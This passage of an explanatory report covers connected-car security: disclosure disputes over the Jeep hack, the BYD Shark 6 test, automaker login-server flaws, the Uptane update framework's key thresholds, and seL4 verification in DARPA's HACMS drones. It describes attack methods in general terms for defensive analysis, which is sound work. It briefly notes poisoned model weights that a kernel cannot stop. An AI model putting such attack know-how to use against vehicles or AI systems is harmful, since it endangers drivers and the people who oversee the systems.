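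Tesla's repair was also much faster. Fiat Chrysler's network block came about nine months after the researchers first contacted the company, and owners still had to install the update after that. The comparison is slightly unfair because Tesla had built its cars to receive large updates over the air. But such a system can also deliver a malicious update to a whole fleet just as quickly if someone steals the signing key.

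### The dispute over public demonstrations

Researchers usually agree that a manufacturer should hear about a flaw before the public does, but they disagree about how long to wait, how much to publish, and whether a dramatic demonstration informs people or just frightens them.

The Jeep case is the strongest evidence for disclosing vulnerabilities publicly. Carmakers had dismissed years of quieter work, and Fiat Chrysler had known about this research for months, but the block was in place within two days of the article's publication. The Impala researchers had kept GM's name secret, and GM took nearly five years to repair its cars.

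Publicity may not have been the only reason Fiat Chrysler fixed the Jeeps. WIRED reported that the company had posted a patch on its website five days before the article appeared, though without explaining the danger. At about the same time, the regulator NHTSA imposed a $105 million penalty on Fiat Chrysler for mishandling 23 earlier recalls, so the company could hardly delay another.

The strongest objection to publication is that it can increase the danger. NHTSA thought attacks were more likely because the researchers were about to release their findings, so their deadline created some of the risk and also helped bring about the repair. The demonstration also put other drivers at risk without their consent. The Impala team had tested on a disused runway, and a closed track would have worked for the Jeep too.

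The 2016 follow-up drew a different complaint from Violet Blue, who covered security for Engadget. She argued that an attack requiring the target's active and informed consent is not a public danger, and that people who think otherwise have been duped. This is a fair criticism of alarming headlines, but it is less convincing when applied to the research, which found weaknesses behind the one that Fiat Chrysler had just repaired.

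Miller and Valasek published more than 300 pages of papers along with their tools, hoping that other researchers would follow. In 2019 Miller called the lack of similar work the biggest disappointment of the project, and named Keen as the only group that had produced any. He also wanted carmakers to disclose which control units require signed code and which cars have gateways or attack detection. Carmakers could publish this without telling an attacker how to get in, and buyers could use it to compare cars.

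Tesla repaired its cars quickly after a private report, so a public demonstration is not always necessary. The important factors seem to be the manufacturer's ability to repair its cars and its expectation that the findings will come out. These cases therefore support giving a manufacturer a firm publication date more clearly than they support releasing the tools. However, there are only a few cases, and the companies differed in many other ways.

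### Where researchers find flaws now

The Jeep attack began in a computer built into the car, but many of the flaws researchers now report are in the apps and online services connected to cars. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes a study by the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology of 413 automotive software flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024.

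The researchers drew the flaws mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database and sorted them by the kind of software affected. External applications accounted for 36.2%, or about 150 flaws. Another 23.5% were in chips and embedded software, and 14.8% were in telematics. The share involving external software was larger than in earlier research covering 2010 to 2019. It was also larger when the team applied the earlier study's method to the new records, so differences in sorting do not fully explain the increase.

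Göteborgs universitet's summary, *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, makes the stronger claim that the security holes have moved from the car's computers to apps and cloud services. The figures support only a partial shift, since chips, embedded software and telematics together make up 38.3% of the flaws, slightly more than external applications.

The largest group of flaws arose during coding, and the next largest during design. The team also scanned 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made code that programmers reuse). Several projects share some of these libraries, so one flaw can affect many products. Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, recommends that manufacturers track the components they use, scan them regularly and plan how to deliver fixes. She also recommends separating driving systems from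 entertainment and external connections, much as the CERT Coordination Center recommended in 2015.

A count of reported flaws is a rough guide to danger. Basu stresses that not every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls, and that the study cannot show what share of cars could be hacked. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The true number may be higher, since the catalogue can include only flaws whose use somebody noticed. The 20 scanned projects may not be typical of the industry.

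Which flaws get reported also depends on where researchers look. A researcher can examine an app for free, while testing a brake controller may require buying a car. Totals also depend on which flaws a study includes. Basu and Staron (2025) counted 1,663 automotive flaws from 2018 to September 2024, or nearly 250 a year, compared with about 150 a year in the newer study.

Repair time also depends on where a flaw is. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2025), in *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, found long delays in patching some critical modules in automotive chips. A company can usually repair its own server without touching any cars. Chip flaws may matter more than their share of the total suggests, because cars remain exposed to them for longer.

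### The BYD Shark 6

In September 2026 the Australian television programme *Four Corners* showed security specialist Dan Hreszczuk taking over functions of a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese plug-in hybrid pickup. Paganini (2026) reported in *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* that the vehicle had been "remotely hacked". The researchers' own account, Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), is more limited.

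The programme had asked them to simulate a manufacturer's existing remote access and show how someone could abuse it, not to find a way in from outside. They installed software on the head unit by hand, after which they could control it remotely. As a precaution, they removed BYD's SIM card and used their own internet connection, so the test did not involve BYD's online services.

The researchers listened through the cabin microphones, operated the door locks and interfered with the audio. They also turned off the headlights and switched on the wipers, but only by wiring a small computer into the CAN bus to imitate a compromised control unit. They did not show that an attacker could control the lights through the head unit.

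The researchers could not reach the cameras because the head unit's internal separation held. They praised that separation but had not tried to gain higher privileges, so the test does not show how well it would withstand a determined attack. They changed no firmware, and none of the accounts report control of the brakes or steering.

BYD reproduced the head-unit flaw. Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026) reports that the company was preparing an over-the-air update to remove the route the researchers had used, but had not given a date. BYD also said that an app could use the microphone or location only after someone accepted a prompt on the screen. The prompt helps against a stranger's app, but is weaker protection against someone who has been alone in the car and may have been able to accept it.

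Fortify Labs withheld its method because the technique is easy to copy and works on some other manufacturers' head units, and the company feared that stalkers and abusive partners would use it. Specialists would recognise the method anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps it from people with little technical skill, who may be the greater danger with this flaw.

In *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims*, Zurvas (2026) sides with BYD and calls the Four Corners programme highly biased for examining only Chinese-built vehicles. Fortify Labs agrees that the risk applies to manufacturers everywhere. But the concern behind the programme remains, since the manufacturer holds the signing keys. Zurvas also reports that BYD was assessing whether its internal network needs extra checks on messages. The planned head-unit update would not add these checks, and someone who wired a device into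 the car could still send false commands.

Other recent work suggests that entertainment systems are still poorly isolated from driving systems in some cars. In *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars*, Laskov (2026) reports that researchers who controlled only the entertainment system could manipulate driver-assistance functions in models from both brands.

Fortify Labs would like buyers to have a cybersecurity star rating alongside the one for crash safety. US senators had proposed something similar in a bill introduced just after the Jeep demonstration. A security rating may become outdated sooner than a crash rating, because vulnerabilities can be discovered after a car leaves the factory, while its crash protection stays much the same. A rating of how quickly a manufacturer repairs its cars, and for how many years, might stay accurate for longer.

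### Two automakers' online services

In early 2026 Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found a way into cars by taking control of the servers that handled customer logins for two manufacturers, which they agreed not to name (*Hacking Two Automakers*, Shah and Curry, 2026). The attack required no flaw in the cars themselves. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an administration console on the servers still had its default password. The software's supplier had advised customers to remove or protect that console before using the system.

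From the servers, the researchers could have logged in as any customer whose account the affected systems managed. If that customer had a connected car, the researchers could have done what the owner's app allowed: see the car's location and data, lock or unlock the doors, and start or stop the engine remotely. They did not report any control of the brakes or steering. They demonstrated the attack on a test car with its owner present, and tested the complete chain only with US accounts and vehicles, although the systems served several regions.

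Both manufacturers repaired the flaw about two hours after hearing of it and replaced the affected credentials. They were faster than Tesla, which took ten days, because they only had to change their own servers. Relying on central servers had also put every customer on those systems at risk at once.

Signed firmware would not have helped here, because the cars' software was unchanged. The unlock command came through the manufacturer's own service and appeared to be from the owner. The harm was limited because the service could send a car only a few kinds of command. Manufacturers that add functions to their apps should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker controlled the server. Some commands are safer if the car accepts them only from someone inside it.

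In July 2026, Shah found another weakness, in the Australian systems of one of the two manufacturers. An attacker could start with a car's number plate, take over the owner's account and unlock the car. The weakness again involved poorly guarded administrator credentials, this time written into the software itself. Mascellino notes that Shah did not say whether the manufacturer had fixed it.

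## Uptane, an update system built to survive stolen keys

Tesla's repairs showed that over-the-air updates can reach a whole fleet within days. An attacker who takes over the update system can reach the fleet just as quickly, and does not need to find a flaw in the brake controller, because the controller will install any update that appears genuine.

Criminals already spread malware through software updates. In August 2026 the security company Kaspersky reported malware that had reached Android-based head units in cars this way. *Android Car Systems Infected With Malware Through Software Updates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the malware added the infected units to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, which relayed internet traffic through them.

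Manufacturers cannot avoid the risk by withholding updates, because known flaws would then remain unfixed. Justin Cappos of New York University (NYU), one of Uptane's designers, says in the Uptane project's white paper that "old software is vulnerable software".

According to the white paper, the usual defence is an encrypted connection and a single signing key. A thief who gets that key controls every unit that accepts updates. Even without the key, an attacker can do harm by sending an old version with a known flaw, or two versions that don't work together, because their signatures are still valid.

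Attackers break into software repositories often enough that it makes sense to plan for it. In *Uptane* (2016), Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues list 17 organisations and software projects, including Microsoft, Adobe and GitHub, whose repositories had been compromised at least once. They designed Uptane to limit the damage when a carmaker's repository is compromised.

### Descent from The Update Framework

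Uptane adapts The Update Framework (TUF), a security system for software repositories such as the Python Package Index, from which programmers download code. TUF divides signing among several roles, each with its own keys, and can require several signatures on one file. Keys expire or can be replaced, and the most sensitive ones stay offline, out of reach of anyone who breaks into the server.

Kuppusamy and colleagues first considered what would happen if a carmaker applied TUF with only small changes. They found that an attacker on the car's internal network could make the car fail without stealing any key. For example, if a control unit had room for only one copy of its software, the attacker could send it random data in place of an update. The unit would detect the mismatch but have no working software left to run. Control units also often lack reliable clocks, so they cannot tell when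 a signed file has expired.

Uptane therefore adds spare storage for the last working version, a trusted source of time, and a signed inventory that each car sends back to its maker. The unit that downloads updates should also broadcast the same information to all the other units at once, so that an attacker cannot show them different sets of updates. Researchers at NYU, the University of Michigan and Southwest Research Institute developed the design with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, and discussed it regularly with the US car industry.

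### The four roles

In Uptane, an image is the complete software for one control unit. Each image comes with metadata, small signed files that describe it. The Uptane standard divides the signing of these files among four roles, each a person or machine that holds the keys for one kind of file.

- The root role lists the valid public keys for all four roles and how many signatures each role needs. To withdraw a stolen key, the manufacturer issues a new root file. Cars accept it only if it carries enough signatures from the old root keys as well as from the new ones.
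- The targets role lists the name, size and hash of each image. It can delegate this work, for example to the supplier of a particular control unit.
- The snapshot role lists the current version of every targets file, so an attacker cannot combine files from different releases.
- The timestamp role identifies the latest snapshot file. Its own file expires quickly, which limits how long an attacker can pass off old information as current.

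### The two repositories

The manufacturer runs two repositories, each with its own set of these roles. The image repository holds every image the manufacturer has approved. People manage it and might update it only once or twice a month, so they can keep its root and targets keys offline, even on a USB stick in a safe deposit box.

The director repository is an automated service that chooses software for each car. It looks up which control units the car contains and what they are running, then signs instructions for that car. It has to do this whenever a car checks for updates, so most of its keys must be online, where an intruder could use them.

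Uptane combines offline and online keys because offline keys alone would be too slow for millions of individual cars, while online keys alone would be too easy to steal. A unit installs an image only if both repositories list it, so an attacker who takes over the director can choose only among images that people have already approved. This is a form of multi-party authorisation in which one of the parties is a machine.

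### Full and partial verification

One control unit in the car, the primary, downloads updates for the others, which Uptane calls secondaries. Every primary must carry out full verification:

1. It obtains the current time from a secure source.
2. It checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files. Each must have enough valid signatures, must not have expired, and must not be older than the version the unit already holds.
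3. If there is something new to install, it makes the same checks on the image repository's files.
4. It compares the two repositories' descriptions of each new image. The size and hash must match, as must the hardware type and release number if the manufacturer includes them.
5. It downloads the image and checks its size and hash.

A failure at any point stops the update, and the unit reports the error.

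Secondaries that are too slow or have too little memory for full verification may use partial verification, which checks only the time, the director's targets file, and then the image itself. This still keeps out an attacker who has no keys, but a unit that never consults the image repository has no protection against false instructions signed with the director's keys.

### Old, frozen and mismatched software

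In a rollback attack, someone replaces current software with an older version that has a known flaw. Uptane units refuse any metadata file with a lower version number than the last one. Each image can also have a release counter, which can be changed only with the image repository's offline keys. A unit that checks the counter against both repositories will refuse an older image even if the attacker controls the director.

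This protection makes it harder to revert to an older release when a new one turns out to be worse. The manufacturer must use its offline keys to sign the older software again with a higher counter. It could avoid this step by never raising the counter, but a thief with the director's keys could then reinstall obsolete software. The Uptane project's *Deployment Best Practices*, a companion to the standard, advises against leaving the counter unchanged.

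In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending a car the last update as though nothing newer existed. Expiry dates limit how long this can work. The companion guide suggests that the director's timestamp, snapshot and targets files expire after about a day. Once they expire, a unit with the correct time can detect the problem, but it cannot install an update that the attacker is blocking.

Two genuine images may also be incompatible. The director checks for such conflicts before it chooses which images to install, and the car's signed inventory shows afterwards whether every unit installed its part of the update.

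### An update for a brake control unit

In the standard's example, a supplier has revised the software for an SUV's brake control unit. Suppose the manufacturer has delegated signing to the supplier and the brake unit performs full verification.

The supplier signs the metadata with its offline keys and sends it and the image to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then confirms by a separate route that the files are authentic, in case someone has compromised the delivery channel. The companion guide suggests a video call in which a known contact at the supplier reads out the hashes.

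Next, the manufacturer adds the files to the image repository and records any conflicts with other units' software. It tries the update on reserved test cars before letting the director offer it to customers.

When a customer's car asks for updates, its primary sends the director the inventory, which contains each unit's signed report of what it is running. The director checks the signatures and finds that the brake software is out of date. It signs instructions that name the new image and this brake unit's serial number, so an attacker cannot reuse them on another car.

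The primary verifies everything and passes the image to the brake unit, which repeats the verification because an attacker may control the primary. The brake unit should keep a copy of its old software and install the new version while the car is parked. It then signs a report of what it installed, and the director receives that report with the next inventory. If the report does not match the instructions, the manufacturer can investigate.

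### What an attacker can do with stolen keys

Kuppusamy and colleagues worked through what attackers could do with different sets of keys. The results depend heavily on which kind of verification a unit performs:

| What the attacker has | Unit with full verification | Unit with partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the network, but no keys | Can block updates but not install malicious software | The same |
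| One supplier's keys | No further power over the car | The same |
| The director's keys | Can combine genuine versions that do not work together | Can install any software, given access to the car's internal network |
| The keys of the director and one supplier, and the image repository's timestamp and snapshot keys | Can install any software on units whose images that supplier signs | Can install any software, as above |

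A thief with a supplier's keys could still try to submit a malicious image to the manufacturer as the supplier's. The main defences are the separate confirmation and the test cars.

Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for every safety-critical unit, and no remote updates for units that can perform neither full nor partial verification. The Uptane standard is more lenient. It says secondaries should perform full verification if possible, but a manufacturer can give a brake unit only partial verification and still conform.

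Uptane also cannot help if an attacker gets into the supplier's development process, as happened at SolarWinds. The standard places this outside its scope and suggests combining Uptane with in-toto, which verifies the steps a company took to produce its software. The standard also excludes reprogramming through the diagnostic port, so a car needs separate protection there.

If someone steals the director's keys, the manufacturer uses the offline root keys to replace them. Units with full verification can securely receive this change over the air, but those with partial verification cannot. The companion guide therefore recommends updating the cars by hand, for example at a dealer, and inspecting them during the same visit. For a large fleet, this would be a recall on the scale of the Jeep's. The theft of a supplier's keys affects only cars with that supplier's software, while the theft of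 the manufacturer's own keys for the image repository could affect all of the manufacturer's cars.

### The arithmetic of a two-of-three rule

Suppose that three people each hold a key and any two of them can approve an update. A thief obtains each key with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The rule fails if the thief gets exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or 0.725%.

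With a single key, the risk would be 5%, so the rule cuts it by a factor of about seven. The manufacturer can also keep issuing updates if one person loses a key. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the risk of theft to 0.0125%, but losing any one key would then stop all updates.

The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If all three keys are on one server, a single break-in exposes them all, and the risk returns to 5%. According to the companion guide, giving any of the director's online roles more than one key therefore has no security benefit.

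A small risk shared by all three keys can more than double the chance that the rule fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes all three, such as a flaw in the type of device that stores them. The rule then fails with a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%, up from 0.725%.

A dishonest administrator does more damage. If one of the three is willing to sign a malicious update, a thief needs only one of the other two keys, and the probability of stealing at least one is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. That is almost twice the risk of relying on a single key held by an honest administrator. An administrator who can use two of the keys, perhaps because a colleague left one as a backup, can approve a malicious update alone.

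The companion guide suggests requiring signatures from five of eight keys for the root role and three of four for the manufacturer's targets role. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, an attacker gets enough keys about 0.0015% of the time for the root role and 0.048% for the targets role. If there is also a 1% chance that a single event exposes all of a role's keys, both figures rise to slightly more than 1%. Keeping the keys apart therefore soon reduces the risk more than requiring additional signatures does. The same is true of any rule that requires several signatures, including one for replacing an AI model's weights.

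For suppliers, the guide sets a minimum of one signature from either of two keys, so that there is a spare if one is lost. This makes theft more likely, since a thief needs only one of them. The guide advises a higher threshold where more control units are at risk, and brake software seems a good candidate.

### Formal verification of the design

Engineers can test whether a particular attack fails, but an update system allows too many message sequences to test them all. In formal verification, a program searches a mathematical model of the system for any sequence that breaks a stated rule. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for the model.

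Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Uptane 2.1 in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. They modelled the two repositories and a car with one primary and two secondaries. They used a program called Tamarin to work out which messages an attacker could forge or resend without breaking the cryptography, then another, Kind 2, to search for violations involving details such as version numbers and dates. Most of the analyses took less than ten minutes on a laptop. In Ioana Boureanu's earlier analysis, which used Tamarin alone, some proofs took more than 20 hours on powerful servers or never finished.

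The researchers checked eight properties. Control units should accept only the latest metadata, never go back to an older image, and never accept an attacker's software. They should not accept instructions to install an incompatible set of images, end up with such a set, or accept an image meant for different hardware. The director should accept only the car's latest inventory and never a forged one.

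Lorch and colleagues tested these properties against nine threat levels, from no attacker to one who had compromised the supply chain. They got a definite answer in 69 of the 72 combinations. They focused on secondaries that perform the minimum partial verification, so the results show the least protection the standard allows.

The analysis proved that, in the model, an attacker without keys cannot install malicious software, even from inside the car's network. Kuppusamy and colleagues had thought that an attacker with the director's keys would also need control of the primary to do so, but Lorch and colleagues found that access to the internal network is enough. On a CAN bus, one compromised unit may provide that access.

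The researchers found five known weaknesses and six new ones. In one case, an attacker without keys could keep a unit on old software by blocking the messages that give it the time. The standard did not specify whether a unit should stop the update when the time is missing, and two passages in the companion guide contradicted each other. According to Uptane's 2022 changelog, version 2.0.0 had also removed references to the project's own time server and left manufacturers to choose a time source.

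Another weakness let an attacker pass off an old inventory as current, which could lead the director to choose the wrong updates. The researchers also found that an attacker can roll back software without any keys if a manufacturer leaves out both the release counters and the rule that version numbers must increase. The standard recommends these protections but does not require them.

The Uptane standards body accepted the findings. Lorch and colleagues report that version 2.1 addressed the inventory problem and that work on the time problem was continuing.

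These proofs apply to the design and may not hold for the software in a particular car. The researchers assumed the cryptography was sound and left delegation to suppliers, which the brake example depends on, out of their model. They also had to interpret ambiguous passages, and could find no complete, freely available implementation to test. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) instead specifies a new update framework and verifies it against a set of security requirements from the start.

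### Adoption, cost and the current version

It is unclear how many cars use Uptane. NYU's *Uptane Releases V.1.1.0 of its Standard; Introduces Deployment Best Practices* (2021) called it widely adopted, citing the suppliers Airbiquity and HERE, and Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system that many large manufacturers use. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a proposal for improving vehicle updates, calls Uptane the current industry standard.

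Neither description shows how much of Uptane a given car implements. Lorch and colleagues found that the version in Automotive Grade Linux omitted core parts of the standard, including some metadata checks. A regulator would learn more by asking which control units perform full verification and who holds the offline keys than by asking whether a car uses Uptane.

The project gives no cost estimate for adopting Uptane. Its companion guide says the added cost is minimal if a manufacturer includes Uptane from the beginning, but hard to estimate for an existing update system. It warns that companies may neglect key replacement, one of the most important parts of the design, to save money. *zk-ScalHard* argues that Uptane also strains bandwidth and slows verification as the number of control units grows, because each unit adds a signed report to the car's inventory.

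The first version of the standard appeared in July 2019, and the current one, 2.1.0, in June 2023. Uptane's *Changelog* (2023) describes 2.1.0 as a minor release, mostly clarifications, with a reference to Scudo, an extension for supply-chain security, as its most significant addition. The Uptane project still listed 2.1.0 as the latest release in June 2026, more than a year and a half after Lorch and colleagues published their analysis, so no new edition had resolved the time problem by then.

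## DARPA's mathematically verified vehicle software

Before researchers verified Uptane's design, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded proofs about vehicle code itself through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. According to Avionics Magazine's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016), the programme started in 2012 and ran in three 18-month phases. DARPA's *HACMS* describes the goal as vehicle software that is functionally correct and has the safety and security properties its designers specified.

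In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards cite the Impala and Jeep experiments as evidence that vehicles needed such software. All three managed the programme for DARPA. They had researchers work on pairs of vehicles, one open to everyone and one restricted. The open aircraft was a hobby quadcopter, and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

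### What a proof about code establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Suppose a car has a function that caps any requested speed at 130 km/h. A test checks one request at a time, but a proof covers every possible request. If the request is above 130, the function returns 130. Otherwise it returns the request, which is at most 130. Either way, the result never exceeds 130. Real programs have too many cases to check by hand, so people write the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step.

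The proof shows only that the software meets its specification, which may omit behavior the car needs. For example, a function that returned zero for every request would satisfy a requirement never to exceed 130, but it would prevent the car from moving.

Proofs also vary in strength. Some tools run automatically on very large programs but rule out only certain kinds of error. Proving full functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification says, takes far more work. According to Fisher and colleagues, it required PhD-level expertise in 2017 and was feasible for programs of around 100,000 lines.

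Most of the new code in HACMS had the weaker kind of guarantee. Engineers wrote much of it in Ivory, a programming language that prevents a program from reading or writing outside its own memory. That rules out the unchecked-length errors that had let outsiders into the Impala. But *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the seL4 kernel, acknowledges that using Ivory does not show that a program does the right thing.

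### How seL4 separates programs

The kernel, seL4, had the full proof. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls every other program's access to memory and devices, so an error there can expose everything else. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of C code because it leaves most of an operating system's work to programs outside the kernel.

A program running on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a "capability" that identifies the object and lists what the program may do with it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so programs cannot forge them. The developers proved that no program can gain more access than the system's access policy allows, and that no program can modify data the policy does not let it modify. If program A may only send messages to program B, A can fill B's message buffer and wake B up, but it cannot change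 B's code or the rest of B's data.

Both aircraft had a flight computer, which kept the aircraft in the air, and a mission computer, which ran seL4 and handled the radio and camera. In the quadcopter's design, the camera software ran on Linux in its own compartment. Commands could reach the flight computer only through a small component that checked whether they came from the authorised ground station. An attacker who took over Linux could send out false camera data but could not send flight commands.

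Unlike the Jeep's head unit, which could rewrite the gateway chip, a compromised compartment on seL4 cannot rewrite the kernel that confines it.

### The attacks

DARPA hired professional penetration testers, known as the Red Team, to attack the vehicles before the work began and after each phase. They first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their source code and their documentation, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

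Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS* case study. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team broke into it within an hour. The attackers could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

After the first phase, the Red Team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, again with all the source code, but failed. The researchers had proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated command.

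In the second phase, the attackers received administrator access to the Linux compartment on each aircraft and could run any code there. After six weeks they had neither escaped from the compartment nor disrupted the flight controls. In one test they destroyed the quadcopter's camera software while it was in the air, and it kept flying.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission while malicious camera software tried to change its route and a virus spread from a USB device plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. Cofer and colleagues note that the helicopter's safety pilot could override the automatic controls, so the danger was less than DARPA implies when it says its team was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots on board during such a test.

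The before-and-after comparison overstates what the proofs achieved. The original quadcopter used unencrypted commands, and the researchers added authentication and redesigned the software as well as verifying parts of it. Authentication alone would have stopped some of the original attacks. The second-phase test is better evidence for seL4, because the attackers were already past the outer defences and only the separation enforced by seL4 could stop them.

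The Red Team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, calls the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and records no failures of isolation in the verified components. The HACMS results do not support DARPA's much broader claim, in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable flaws in nearly all US military systems. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the tools did not yet prove the security of the whole system, even for these aircraft.

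The tests also excluded radio jamming and attacks on the hardware. The designers treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft, so someone with stolen credentials could still have destroyed it.

### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold:

- The hardware works as the mathematical model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
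- About 340 lines of low-level code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel. The software that drives them therefore needs its own verification.
- For confidentiality, no secret leaks through the time that operations take. The integrity proof does not need this assumption.

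The proofs apply only once the kernel has loaded correctly. They do not help if someone replaces the kernel before the machine starts, so a vehicle also needs a signature check like the one Tesla added to its gateway.

The configuration has to be right too. A system like the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. If a designer mistakenly gives the camera compartment write access to the flight software, the kernel will allow the write, and its proofs will still hold. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes tools that reduce this risk. Developers specify the intended access rights, and on some versions of seL4 a verified program sets up the system to match.

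The Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the developers finished the main proof in 2009, though people have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. That record comes from seL4's own developers, but outside researchers found a similar pattern in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code). When they tested several compilers with random programs, the only bugs they found in CompCert were in its unverified front end or its model of the hardware, according to Fisher and colleagues.

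A product that uses seL4 may not run a verified version. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, from November 2025, describes a fix for a flaw that could crash the kernel on some Intel-type processors. The flaw had existed since version 4.0.0, but only in configurations without proofs. Later releases fixed more unverified code. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0, released in the second half of 2026. The proofs also do not cover a single seL4 kernel running across several processor cores.

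### Cost and learned components

Formal verification is expensive. Fisher and colleagues put the effort of designing and writing seL4 at two person-years, and the effort of proving it correct at 11. The team spent another nine on its tools. The helicopter's original mission computer had 87,000 lines of code. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, verifying all of it would have taken:

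8.7 × 11 ≈ 96 person-years.

This is only a rough guide, because some programs are much easier to verify. CompCert, for example, took three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof. But experts in formal methods are scarce. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

Boeing avoided most of this cost by leaving much of the helicopter's software unverified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a simplified version of the process. Engineers first put the whole mission system in one compartment on top of seL4, which did not make it safer. They then split it into several compartments, rewrote the critical parts, and left the old camera software in a compartment where it could do little harm. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, which suggests that a manufacturer that can reuse a verified kernel does not need a large team of proof experts.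 According to the article, the process costs less than traditional testing. That may be true for a new system built on seL4, but whoever changes the kernel must also update its proof.

Another objection is that proofs of this kind do not cover components that learn. An engineer can specify precisely what a kernel should do, but nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers cannot prove that a network trained to recognise pedestrians is correct.

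The usual reply is to limit what the learned component can do. In the third phase of HACMS, researchers gave both aircraft a small verified program that kept them inside a set area by overriding any other software that would have taken them out of it. The program worked the same way whether an attacker or an ordinary fault was responsible, and seL4 protected it from tampering. A car could similarly run a learned driving system in one compartment and a verified speed limiter in another, with the limiter between the driving system and the motor. The learned system could then choose a speed but not change the limit.

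This works well for limits that depend on a few reliable measurements, such as "stay below 130 km/h" if the car can trust its speed sensor. "Do not hit pedestrians" is much harder, because the limiter would need its own learned component to recognise pedestrians. The seL4 developers acknowledge that their method becomes less useful when a property depends on large or numerous trusted components. A verified kernel can also stop other programs from altering a model's weights in memory, but it does not help if the weights were already poisoned when the system loaded them.

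### seL4 in vehicles

The clearest example of seL4 in a production car comes from NIO, a Chinese electric carmaker. A talk listed in the seL4 Summit's *seL4 in Software Defined Vehicles* (2024) describes how the company delivered SkyOS-M, an operating system built on seL4, in a car from its ONVO brand. By September 2025, SkyOS was in vehicles from all three of NIO's brands, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO's SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025). But NIO's slides identify only two of SkyOS's four versions as based on seL4, so a car with SkyOS may use seL4 for only some of its functions.

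Carmakers often want one processor to run both urgent and less important tasks. seL4 has a configuration for this, which the seL4 Foundation calls indispensable for uses such as cars. This configuration had no proof of functional correctness until 2026, and that proof covers only RISC-V processors. In July 2026, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* described the corresponding proof for 64-bit Arm processors as still in progress. Work on these proofs also uncovered several of the flaws that the release fixed.

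Military projects are at an earlier stage. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* describe a proof of concept that runs software for US Army robotic ground vehicles on seL4, and a demonstration on a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers or police can throw into a building. The robot's designers also have to consider physical tampering, since an enemy could pick it up and take it apart.

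### AI-assisted verification

Language models could greatly reduce the labor of writing proofs. They suit this task because the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof, so a model's mistake wastes time but does not make the software less safe.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang et al. (2026) developed AutoReal, a system for proving theorems from projects such as seL4, and report a success rate of 53.88% in one evaluation. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines language models with a proof assistant and also tests the method on seL4. These tests may overstate how well a model would do on new software. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so a model may have seen them in training, and people had already worked out which theorems to prove. But both papers date from early 2026, and newer models are probably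 better at this.

Other researchers are using AI for more of the process. In the 2026 summit abstracts, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes AI agents that design, write, test and verify components for seL4 systems, as part of DARPA's PROVERS programme. People still help with the design, with deciding and checking which properties the software must have, and with audits.

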